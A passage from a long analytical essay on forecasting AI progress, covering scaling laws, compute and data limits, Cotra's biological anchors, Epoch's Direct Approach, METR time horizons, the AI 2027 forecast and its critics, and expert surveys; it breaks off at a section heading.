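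Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple make the strongest case for predictability in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They relate benchmark scores directly to compute, without using the loss. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the share of correct answers after an adjustment for guessing, C is the compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α were 0.2 and Q were 40%, three successive tenfold increases in compute would raise Q to 56%, 69% and 79%. They fitted the formula on smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on the worst, a set of school mathematics problems.

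That is a good result, but the extrapolation is short. Compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a factor of 6.7 corresponds to about 14 months of growth. The largest run in the Apple study used around 4 × 10²² FLOP, while leading runs have probably passed 10²⁶. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted only scores at least five points above chance, which leaves out the region where jumps begin. They cite one longer extrapolation, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on a programming test from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Individual problems did not always follow the trend.

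Other researchers have stopped looking for one formula that fits every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict how scores develop, using the training records of public models. Its predictions on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

These methods work best when the models differ only in scale. Research that Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on finds that models with equal loss have equal ability as long as the training data stay the same. When the data differ, models with almost identical losses can perform quite differently, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which also notes that earlier scaling studies had not tried their methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language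 Model Capabilities* (2026) attributes large differences between models trained with similar compute to post-training, the further training that follows the initial training on text. Because developers change their data and post-training from one generation to the next, a company can forecast the next model in a series more reliably than an outsider can forecast the best model in the world three years from now.

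### From test scores to work and money

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform on tests and in real use. Test questions sometimes leak into the training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Tests also leave out much of the complexity of ordinary work. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote code that ran, but people had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

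The benefit also depends on who uses the model. In some studies, software developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster. In another, experienced programmers working on complex code took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them more productive. This research covers models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less checking. But it still shows that the same gain in test scores can have different effects on how much work people get done.

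A small gain in accuracy can sometimes make an AI system much more useful. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60% of ten-step jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 90%. A four-point gain on a test might therefore mean that a company no longer has to supervise the tool. A forecaster who sees scores levelling off near the top of a benchmark could underestimate the practical effect of further gains.

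Scaling laws do not predict how useful work translates into economic effect. Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements matched what scaling laws predicted, as a sign that more scaling may not always bring proportionate economic value. But this is one product from one company. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks and probably took less compute to train, so OpenAI may have retired GPT-4.5 because a more efficient model had overtaken it, which would itself be progress. Still, someone who had extrapolated only from the size of training runs would have expected too much commercial success from GPT-4.5 and too little ability from GPT-5.

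Adoption of AI can lag years behind its capabilities. Coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and staff training. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise or money to install AI. Because of these delays, two forecasts that start from the same test score can differ by a decade.

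### A law in compute, not in time

None of the formulas contains a date, so even with an accurate scaling law, a forecaster can't predict the loss in 2030 without estimating how much compute someone will have bought by then. The improvement from 1.94 to 1.81 in the worked example requires a hundredfold increase in compute. That takes a little under three years if compute grows fivefold a year, but between six and seven if it only doubles each year.

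Bengio and colleagues write in their key points that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, and a few pages later that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. If compute grows fivefold each year, the gap between those figures is two years of growth.

They think the trend is technically feasible until around 2030. The largest runs would then use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and chip production could support 100,000 times. Electricity could fall short, because the largest runs in 2030 would need between 4 and 16 gigawatts and American plans for new power supply would probably support runs of around 10. They put the most emphasis on uncertainty about funding. A leading training run already costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut their spending, and the forecast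 progress could then come years late even if the scaling law holds.

### When text runs short

Data is the only limit that appears in the formula. Bengio and colleagues estimate that there are about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 18 trillion. If that estimate is right, there is already too little of this text for the largest runs to follow the recommendation, at least without repeating text.

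With the refitted constants, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.895. If the developer could get no more data, making the model ten times larger would lower the loss to 1.872, and making it infinitely large would lower it only to 1.854. Kaplan and colleagues had also found that increasing either model size or data brings diminishing returns when the other stays fixed.

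Developers have several ways around the shortage, none of them certain. They can repeat text, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they trained on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over, but the formula from that study assumes that most text is new. They can use video, which could supply 1,000 trillion tokens or more, though a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph. They can also have models write new training material, which works best in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Without such checks in creative writing or strategic planning, errors may build up as each generation of models learns from the one before. A shortage of text could therefore slow progress in some abilities and have little effect on others.

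### Scaling something else

The laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from two other uses of compute. The formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b includes neither. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and rewards strengthen whatever produced good results. The other is inference-time compute, in which developers let a finished model do more calculation on each question, often by writing out intermediate steps before it answers.

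The simplest form of inference-time scaling is to let a model attempt a problem more than once. A model that solves a programming problem 10% of the time would have about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, which is useful if something can pick out the attempt that worked. Real attempts aren't independent, so Krajewski and colleagues measured the effect on a programming benchmark. The logarithm of the success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts, and extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute.

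Reasoning models, which combine reinforcement learning with long written-out reasoning, made large gains on hard problems. When FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, came out in 2024, the best systems scored under 2%. GPT-5 reached about 25% the following year. Someone forecasting from pre-training alone would have had no reason to expect such large gains so soon. But Bengio and colleagues had evidence mostly from mathematics and programming, and they considered it an open question how far the gains would carry over to fields such as law.

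New methods can also suddenly improve performance without any increase in model size. Models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Existing models were already capable of this, and trends in compute could not have predicted when someone would try it.

### Diminishing returns and predicted walls

The scaling formulas support critics who expect diminishing returns. Each further cut in the loss takes many times more compute than the one before. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight bend in their data, so projections from very small models differed from projections from larger ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that returns may also diminish economically, with ever larger investments needed to maintain the same rate of improvement.

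Defenders answer that the curve has held over a very wide range of compute. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts that range at a million-fold to a billion-fold increase, and notes that larger scale overcame many limits of early models such as GPT-1, which could rarely write a coherent paragraph. The optimistic view is often called the "Scaling Hypothesis", and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) expected scaling to account for a significant part of AI progress over the following years.

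Critics and defenders are often talking about different curves. A critic can be right that pre-training gives less for each extra dollar, while a defender is right that test scores keep rising. In late 2024, for example, news reports of trouble with the next large models led Narayanan and colleagues to ask whether progress was slowing, but the following year reasoning models made large gains on the hardest tests. Progress continued partly because developers scaled something other than pre-training. This counts against the critics' forecast of a slowdown in test scores, and also against the idea, which some defenders share, that progress follows a single curve.

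### Which way the omissions point

Premise 3 is true of scaling laws. They have no terms for money, chips, electricity, regulators or customers, and predicting test scores from loss is reliable only over short extrapolations and under stable conditions. Forecasters don't necessarily make the same omissions. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that range from a complete stall to AI that matches people in cognitive work. The report treats all four as plausible but gives no probabilities, so it is hard to tell how much weight its experts give to a stall.

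The omitted factors can make progress slower or faster than a compute trend suggests, which is a problem for premise 4. A shortage of investment or text would slow progress, while better algorithms speed it up. Bengio and colleagues report that algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Over five years, that is equivalent to having between 32 and about 7,800 times as much compute, and the uncertainty in that range could be larger than most errors about chips or power.

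These influences are linked. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and most of the compute that AI companies buy goes into research and development instead of final training runs. If money ran short, companies would buy fewer chips, and algorithmic progress would probably slow too. A forecaster who had counted on better algorithms to make up for any shortfall in chips would then have overestimated both.

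Whether the factors that scaling laws omit speed up or slow down progress also depends on what is being forecast. For test scores, the clearest recent omission is reasoning methods, which made progress faster than pre-training alone would have suggested. For economic effects, most of what the formulas leave out causes delay, so critics of expert forecasts have a stronger case against forecasts about hospitals and small firms than against forecasts of next year's benchmark results.

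## How compute and time trends are turned into dates

Scaling laws contain no dates, so a forecaster who wants one has to estimate how much compute a given kind of AI will need, how much the largest training runs use now, and how fast that amount is growing. If it grows by the same factor g every year, the wait in years is log(needed ÷ available) ÷ log g. The calculation is simple, but forecasters disagree about the inputs.

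The first forecasters to try this estimated when computers would match the human brain's computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same method in about 2000 and both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Estimates of the brain's computing power range from about 10¹² to more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the method could support many different dates. It also didn't account for training, which takes far more compute than running a model.

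### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the 2020 draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* while she was a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. She defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when a developer could first afford the compute to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies of it were running.

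To estimate the compute, she asked how much had gone into "training" the human brain. That question has no single answer, so she used six and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the central estimates, all for the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | What it measures | Compute needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
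| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
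| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

The horizon in this table is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, the effect is clear immediately, but for one learning to run a company, it might take months to see. Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in her report.

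She then projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She compared the compute developers could afford with the compute needed in each year, and got a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

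Six years later, Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress looks like a bigger problem than the horizon length. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, relies on John Crox's comparison of Cotra's inputs with later estimates by Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of compute. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch's figure was about 200%. Over ten years, her rate compounds to a 14-fold gain and Epoch's to a 59,000-fold gain. Effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year in Epoch's figures and 3.6-fold in hers.

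A simplified version of the model shows how the growth rate affects the date. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, a gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude. Developers would close that gap in 2041 if growth is 3.6-fold a year, and in 2031 if it is 10.7-fold. Cotra's actual median was later than 2041 because she also included higher anchors and let growth slow down. Crox found a similar effect in a successor model by Tom Davidson. Davidson had added the speed-up from AI doing AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch's inputs, the median moved to 2030.

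Cotra had based her rate mainly on one paper, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise for a narrow test more easily than for a transformative task, and she acknowledged that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve far more slowly on easy tasks than on hard ones, and AlexNet's task had become easy. So even the unadjusted AlexNet rate of about 68% a year would have been too low.

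Cotra had therefore extrapolated compute, as experts do according to premise 2, and her largest known mistake pushed her forecast later. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so her date can't yet be shown to be too late. Astral Codex Ten judges the 2050s implausible, but largely because forecasters now expect transformative AI sooner, which doesn't prove her date wrong. Holden Karnofsky, whose definition of transformative AI Cotra had used, accepted most of the specific criticisms of her method. He still valued it for setting limits on the date, as the title of Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates.

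By August 2022 Cotra had moved her own median for transformative AI to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) says the most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for what counted. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought automating AI research would be enough, because if the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems doing that work ten times as fast could finish in one. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten, and progress on several benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations. She put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. When a reader asked why the probability rose so much more slowly after 2040, she replied that developers could not keep raising their spending so fast.

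She acknowledged that social pressure might also have influenced her forecast. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said the opposite. She wrote that she spent "hardly any time visualizing concrete worlds where they move slow". This comes close to admitting premise 1, but it describes the effect of a social circle, which she had noticed and wasn't sure how to correct for. She also named a pressure against revising her dates, since a large revision would make her earlier report look less reasonable.

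### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI objected that Cotra's model had many free variables and that her estimates of the compute required spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. They added that nobody could test a model that forecasts only human-level AI before such AI arrives. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), they started from the scaling law fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues rather than from the brain. They reasoned that if experts can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model must be at least as competent as the scientist. A model could also be that competent without passing this test, just as a program can play Go superbly without playing like a person. Their method, the Direct Approach, therefore gives a soft upper limit on the compute needed.

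The calculation starts by subtracting E, the loss due to the unpredictability of text, from a model's predicted loss. This difference is the loss that a better model could remove, and for Chinchilla it is about 0.25. It is also the average evidence per token that a perfect judge gets about whether a person or the model wrote the text. To become 90% sure, the judge needs on average (0.9 − 0.1) × ln 9 ÷ 0.25, or about 7 tokens.

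Epoch's staff guessed in an internal poll that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, which means 370 tokens for Chinchilla. Epoch counted a model as transformative if a human judge would need about as many tokens as a scientific manuscript contains, with a midpoint near 21,000 and an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000. The midpoint is 57 times the figure for Chinchilla, so the excess loss has to shrink 57-fold. Halving the excess loss takes about 100 times the compute, and a 57-fold reduction is nearly six halvings. Chinchilla used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the transformative model would need roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. Because this is an upper limit, Epoch then moved the distribution closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest run at the time, which lowers the estimate to about 10³² FLOP.

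Small changes early in this chain have enormous effects on the final result. The middle 70% of Epoch's range for the human slowdown runs from about 10 to 290, and the compute requirement differs by almost ten orders of magnitude between those two values. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calls this parameter perhaps the most subjective of all. The result also depends on the constants in the scaling law. Using the constants that Besiroglu and others refitted in 2024, the same steps give about 3 × 10³² before the final adjustment, several hundred times less than with the published constants.

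To get a date, Epoch projected spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency, multiplied them to get effective compute for each year, and recorded when it passed the requirement. Epoch repeated this many times with different values drawn from each range, and used the share of runs that had passed the requirement by a given year as the probability of passing it by then.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of Epoch's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament to test how much the inputs matter. At the time, Epoch expected spending on the largest run to grow by 34 to 91% a year. The superforecasters' forecasts implied growth of 6 to 11%, and the experts' implied 6 to 20%. About a third of the experts worked in fields unrelated to AI or existential risk. Both groups also expected slower algorithmic progress than Epoch did. Epoch's inputs gave a median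 of 2036, the experts' gave 2052 and the superforecasters' gave 2065. Spending growth accounted for the largest share of the difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

In October 2023 Epoch raised its range for spending growth to between 146 and 246% a year, because it decided that the trend for all significant training runs was a better guide than the trend for the largest ones, which it had been using. Spending grows about tenfold in five years at 60% a year, and 243-fold at 200%. A later version of the model has a median of 2029, seven years earlier than the median in the version Hadshar used. Some of that shift may come from other revisions, but the choice between the two historical trends clearly moves the date by years.

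### What a model gives and what its authors believe

One widely quoted version of the Direct Approach gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033. Read as a forecast by Epoch's staff, this would be a good example of experts expecting AI to advance very fast. But Besiroglu said that researchers at Epoch tended to expect slower progress than the model suggested. Epoch AI likewise warns readers not to take the results for the authors' overall views and presents them as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict. (That 2025 passed without transformative AI says little about the model, since an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten.)

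The tournament forecasters' direct predictions were even further from the model's. Using the superforecasters' own figures for spending and algorithms, the model gave transformative AI a 53% chance by 2070, but they gave it 3.75% when asked directly. For the experts, the model gave 65% and the direct answer was 16%. Part of the gap arises because the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. The rest presumably reflects factors the model leaves out or the forecasters' disbelief in its method. Their inputs alone would therefore suggest that they expected much faster progress than they did.

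The results of Cotra's 2020 model, however, were close to what she believed overall. Critics who quote a date from a compute model therefore have to check in each case whether anyone believed it. One reader complained that *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* treated an upper bound as a full forecast. Its author replied that his own estimate was lower, at about 10³² FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude.

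Premise 3 says that forecasters fail to discount a model for what it omits, so the gap at Epoch counts against the premise. But a discount that exists only in the researchers' heads can be biased by the selection and wishful thinking that AI Impacts described, whereas anyone can inspect and change the model's growth rates.

### Extending the time horizon

METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that systems can complete, which requires no assumptions about brains or indistinguishable text. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Sarma and colleagues report that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and that its growth may have sped up since. They write that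 AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if the longer trend held, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster one did.

A forecaster extends the trend by multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings needed, log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon). In spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a full-time work-year, about 2,000 hours, is a 125-fold increase, or about 7 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts: 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and 196 days since 2019.

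| Doubling time | To a work-month (167 hours) at 50% success | To a work-year at 50% success | To a work-year at 80% success* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 131 days | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 196 days | 1.8 years | 3.7 years | 5.0 years |

*If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

Counting from spring 2026, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a work-year between late 2027 and late 2029. The starting point is uncertain because 16 hours is a lower bound. METR considers measurements above that length unreliable because its present set of tasks contains too few long ones. If the true horizon was 32 hours, one doubling has already happened, and every date in the table should be three to six months earlier.

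The last column of the table matters because a system that fails half the time is too unreliable to do an employee's job. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used the stricter standard of 80% success. Assuming doublings every 170 days, it projected that AI would reach this standard on month-long tasks in four years, which implies that the best 80% horizon at the time was under half an hour. The author wasn't very confident about extrapolating that far ahead.

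Test tasks also tend to have a clear goal and a way to check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revises its forecast for AI progress in 2026 from a bit slower than in 2025 to a decent amount faster, but the finding in its title is limited to software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to verify. When a computer can check success, an AI system can try, fail and try again, even on a long job. Managing a team or planning a product rarely allows this, so a horizon measured on checkable tasks may overstate what a system can do in such work.

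The required horizon is also disputed. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI may never need a horizon of years, because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. It also reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project think AI could seriously accelerate its own development with a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. Using a work-month instead of a work-year as the threshold halves the wait in the table.

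The date also depends on the shape of the trend. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 131 days, the seven doublings would take 1.9 years. If each took 10% longer, they would take 3.4 years. Both are small departures from a constant doubling time, and it would be hard to tell them apart with the data so far.

### AI 2027 and its critics

The best-known forecast of this kind accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months. One of the forecast's models extended METR's trend to the time horizon at which an AI system could replace the best human programmers, and accounted for AI speeding up research along the way.

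In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was a version of the model in which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. The durations T, 0.9T, 0.81T and so on never add up to more than 10T, so if the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months. Assuming this curve therefore leads to an early date almost regardless of the starting horizon or the data. titotal argued that the evidence for the curve was thin and that other curves fitted the same few points. titotal also objected that the assumed speed-up from AI-assisted research, when projected backwards, did not match METR's record of past progress.

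Eli Lifland, who had led work on the timelines forecast, replied for the authors. He accepted some of the errors and corrected the model, which moved its dates somewhat later, but he didn't accept that the forecast was worthless. The authors argue that the curve must accelerate because an AI system able to do any task a person can, however long the task takes, would have an unlimited horizon. A steady exponential never reaches one, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point. That is correct if such a system is coming, but it doesn't show that the bend comes within the next few doublings, and the date depends on when it comes.

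In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, released a new model that predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. The main reason it gave was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, which is close to titotal's second objection. An outsider had found a real weakness by reading the code, and the forecasters eventually revised their forecast in line with the criticism.

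The authors have also compared the scenario with events. They first estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, later raised this to about 75%, and in August 2026 gave a range of 70 to 90%. An event the scenario places two years after publication would take about 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and about 27 months at 90%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* moves the scenario's rapid phase, in which AI research accelerates and superintelligence arrives, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

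The authors graded their own predictions. They decided how to score vague predictions and how to combine different kinds into a single percentage, so the rise from 65% towards 90% may partly reflect a change in scoring. They published a spreadsheet of the quantitative predictions and their outcomes, so others can check that part. If the grades are roughly right, the scenario was too fast, as critics of expert forecasts would expect. But it was already much faster than most experts expected. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and progress at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027* could still reach that point well before then.

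### Uncertain numbers and uncertain equations

The models give probabilities for a range of dates, so none of them is deterministic in the everyday sense. Some of the ranges are very wide. Cotra's model left a 22% chance that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100. The later version of the Direct Approach leaves a 9% chance, although its median is 2029.

Most of that spread is parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into an equation. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the equation describes the world at all, and running a simulation ten thousand times doesn't measure it. A forecaster who treated METR's three doubling times as her only source of uncertainty would be overconfident even though she gave a range. She would be certain that the work-year horizon would arrive between late 2027 and late 2029, because her model couldn't produce a stall, a sudden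 leap or a task that gets harder in some new way as it gets longer.

Forecasters sometimes understate their uncertainty even about a model's parameters. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had entered the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress as single values, and concluded that her model was overconfident. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts.

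Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that their analysis assumes the scaling law's form and exact constants are correct, and they write that people should doubt both. They apply the curve at an excess loss 57 times smaller than Chinchilla's, far below that of any model Hoffmann's team trained. Cotra made a small allowance for the same kind of doubt by assigning 10% to "all anchors too low", but this covered only errors that would make AI arrive later.

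Factors the model leaves out could make the date earlier or later. Cotra's projections did not account for events that might halt AI research, and a reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noted that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no such delay would look bad in hindsight. Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of AI arriving very soon, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could slow it, and understated the chance for later decades, when researchers would probably have found other ways to build it.

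Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, gave more weight to those other routes. He expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant, arguing that if existing methods would only succeed in the 2050s, researchers would find something better first. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such method has appeared, but existing methods have improved so quickly that his preference for earlier dates has held up better than his argument for it.

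Comparing unrelated models shows how much the forecast dates depend on the equation. Epoch's *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* found that models of how AI develops, like Cotra's, gave earlier dates than models that ignore the details and start from general base rates. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's model or Davidson's, although both have shaped what governments and funders expect.

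## What experts rely on, and whether they expect faster progress than others

Few AI researchers build compute models like Cotra's. Premise 2 is the broader claim that experts in general forecast by extending the growth of compute and data. Surveys have tested this in several ways, and experts' answers depend a good deal on the question.

### Compute will grow, and may not be enough

In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, which is hard to reconcile with premise 1. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an online essay, offers one reason for this doubt. It argues that AI models can't learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text, and that more compute or data won't fix this. But we can infer little from the survey answer about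 when respondents expect AGI, because a researcher could expect scaling to fail and still expect a new method to succeed by 2030.

An earlier group of experts expected compute to keep growing rapidly. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. Respondents saw an OpenAI chart in which the compute behind landmark AI systems doubled every three and a half months, and estimated how likely this trend was to continue. In aggregate, they gave it a better than 75% chance of lasting another ten years.

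Doubling every three and a half months for ten years multiplies compute about 20 billion times. Even if the same calculation became 100 times cheaper, a training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would cost over $200 trillion in 2028, more than the world economy produces in a year. Compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or about 10 million times over a decade. Respondents may have thought the question was only whether compute would keep growing exponentially, whatever the rate, which has been right so far. But if they expected growth to keep following the line on the chart, they made the mistake that critics describe.

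The same respondents didn't think progress depended on compute alone, though. When asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited compute, 51% said the pace would at least double. Gruetzemacher and colleagues present this as agreement that compute helps. It also means nearly half expected less than a doubling, and someone who believed that compute determines progress would have expected far more.

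Some experts went wrong because they didn't extrapolate. Scott Aaronson's *On being wrong about AI* (2023) describes his own case. In 2009 Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who later took a two-year position at OpenAI, said that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. He thought of this as radical uncertainty, since he knew of no trend that reliably led to human-level AI. Looking back, he thinks he demanded proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from people who expected things to stay the same. In 2014 it struck him that training on all the text on the internet should produce a much better chatbot, but he assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying it.

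Aaronson still knows of no principle that would have let him predict what scaling did. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, replied under the post that the theory of the time had suggested such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future, so his pessimism came from technical knowledge. Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote that some of Kurzweil's extrapolations seemed wildly optimistic to him, yet many had turned out better than Norvig's own predictions. A post about being wrong will attract people who were wrong, so we can't tell from these replies how common the error was. They do show that experts can underestimate progress, while the critics expect them to overestimate it.

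### The reasons forecasters give

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks experts for their reasons as well as their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel about once a month for at least three years. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. For most quantities, panelists give a median and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the result, and they explain their answers in writing. The organisers pay them to take part and award prizes for accuracy.

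Experts who expected fast progress often cited trends. Some pointed to growth in compute, and others to METR's time horizons, rising scores on FrontierMath or Waymo's robotaxi service, which was more than doubling in size every year. Most of these are trends in results, which a forecaster can extend without knowing anything about scaling laws. These experts also expected funding to continue and AI to speed up its own development.

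Slow forecasters cited the cost of energy, the need for better training data, the decade or more it takes to get a drug approved, and the difficulty of moving a self-driving system from Phoenix to Boston. Some thought investment in AI was a bubble. Many doubted that current language models could improve much further without a new design. According to premise 3, experts leave out most of these obstacles.

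Forecasters who expected slow progress also extrapolated, and the two sides often disagreed about which past record to extend. Some who expected slow progress argued that AI was nearing the flat part of an S-curve. When forecasting whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions chosen in 2000, many pointed out that mathematicians had settled only one of them in 25 years.

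Murphy and colleagues summarise these explanations with words such as "many" and "common" instead of counting them, so the report doesn't show how many experts relied mainly on compute. The panel also awards prizes for good explanations, which might encourage people to mention obstacles that had little effect on their forecasts.

Comparing the forecasts with recent trends is a better test. When the panel answered, the best FrontierMath score had risen from about 1% to 19% in roughly a year. At 18 points a year it would pass 90% in 2029, but the median expert predicted only 75% by the end of 2030. The median expert stayed close to the trend for self-driving cars, which provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Doubling that share every year gives 17% by the end of 2030, and the median expert predicted 20%. Experts expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by the end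 of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

So experts forecast slower progress than the trend implied in mathematics, where frictions hardly apply, but followed the trend for vehicles, where frictions apply a great deal. The vehicle forecast seems to fit the critics' description best. Experts may have had good reasons for it, since several noted that the technology already worked and would improve as more cars collected data.

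### Experts, superforecasters and the public

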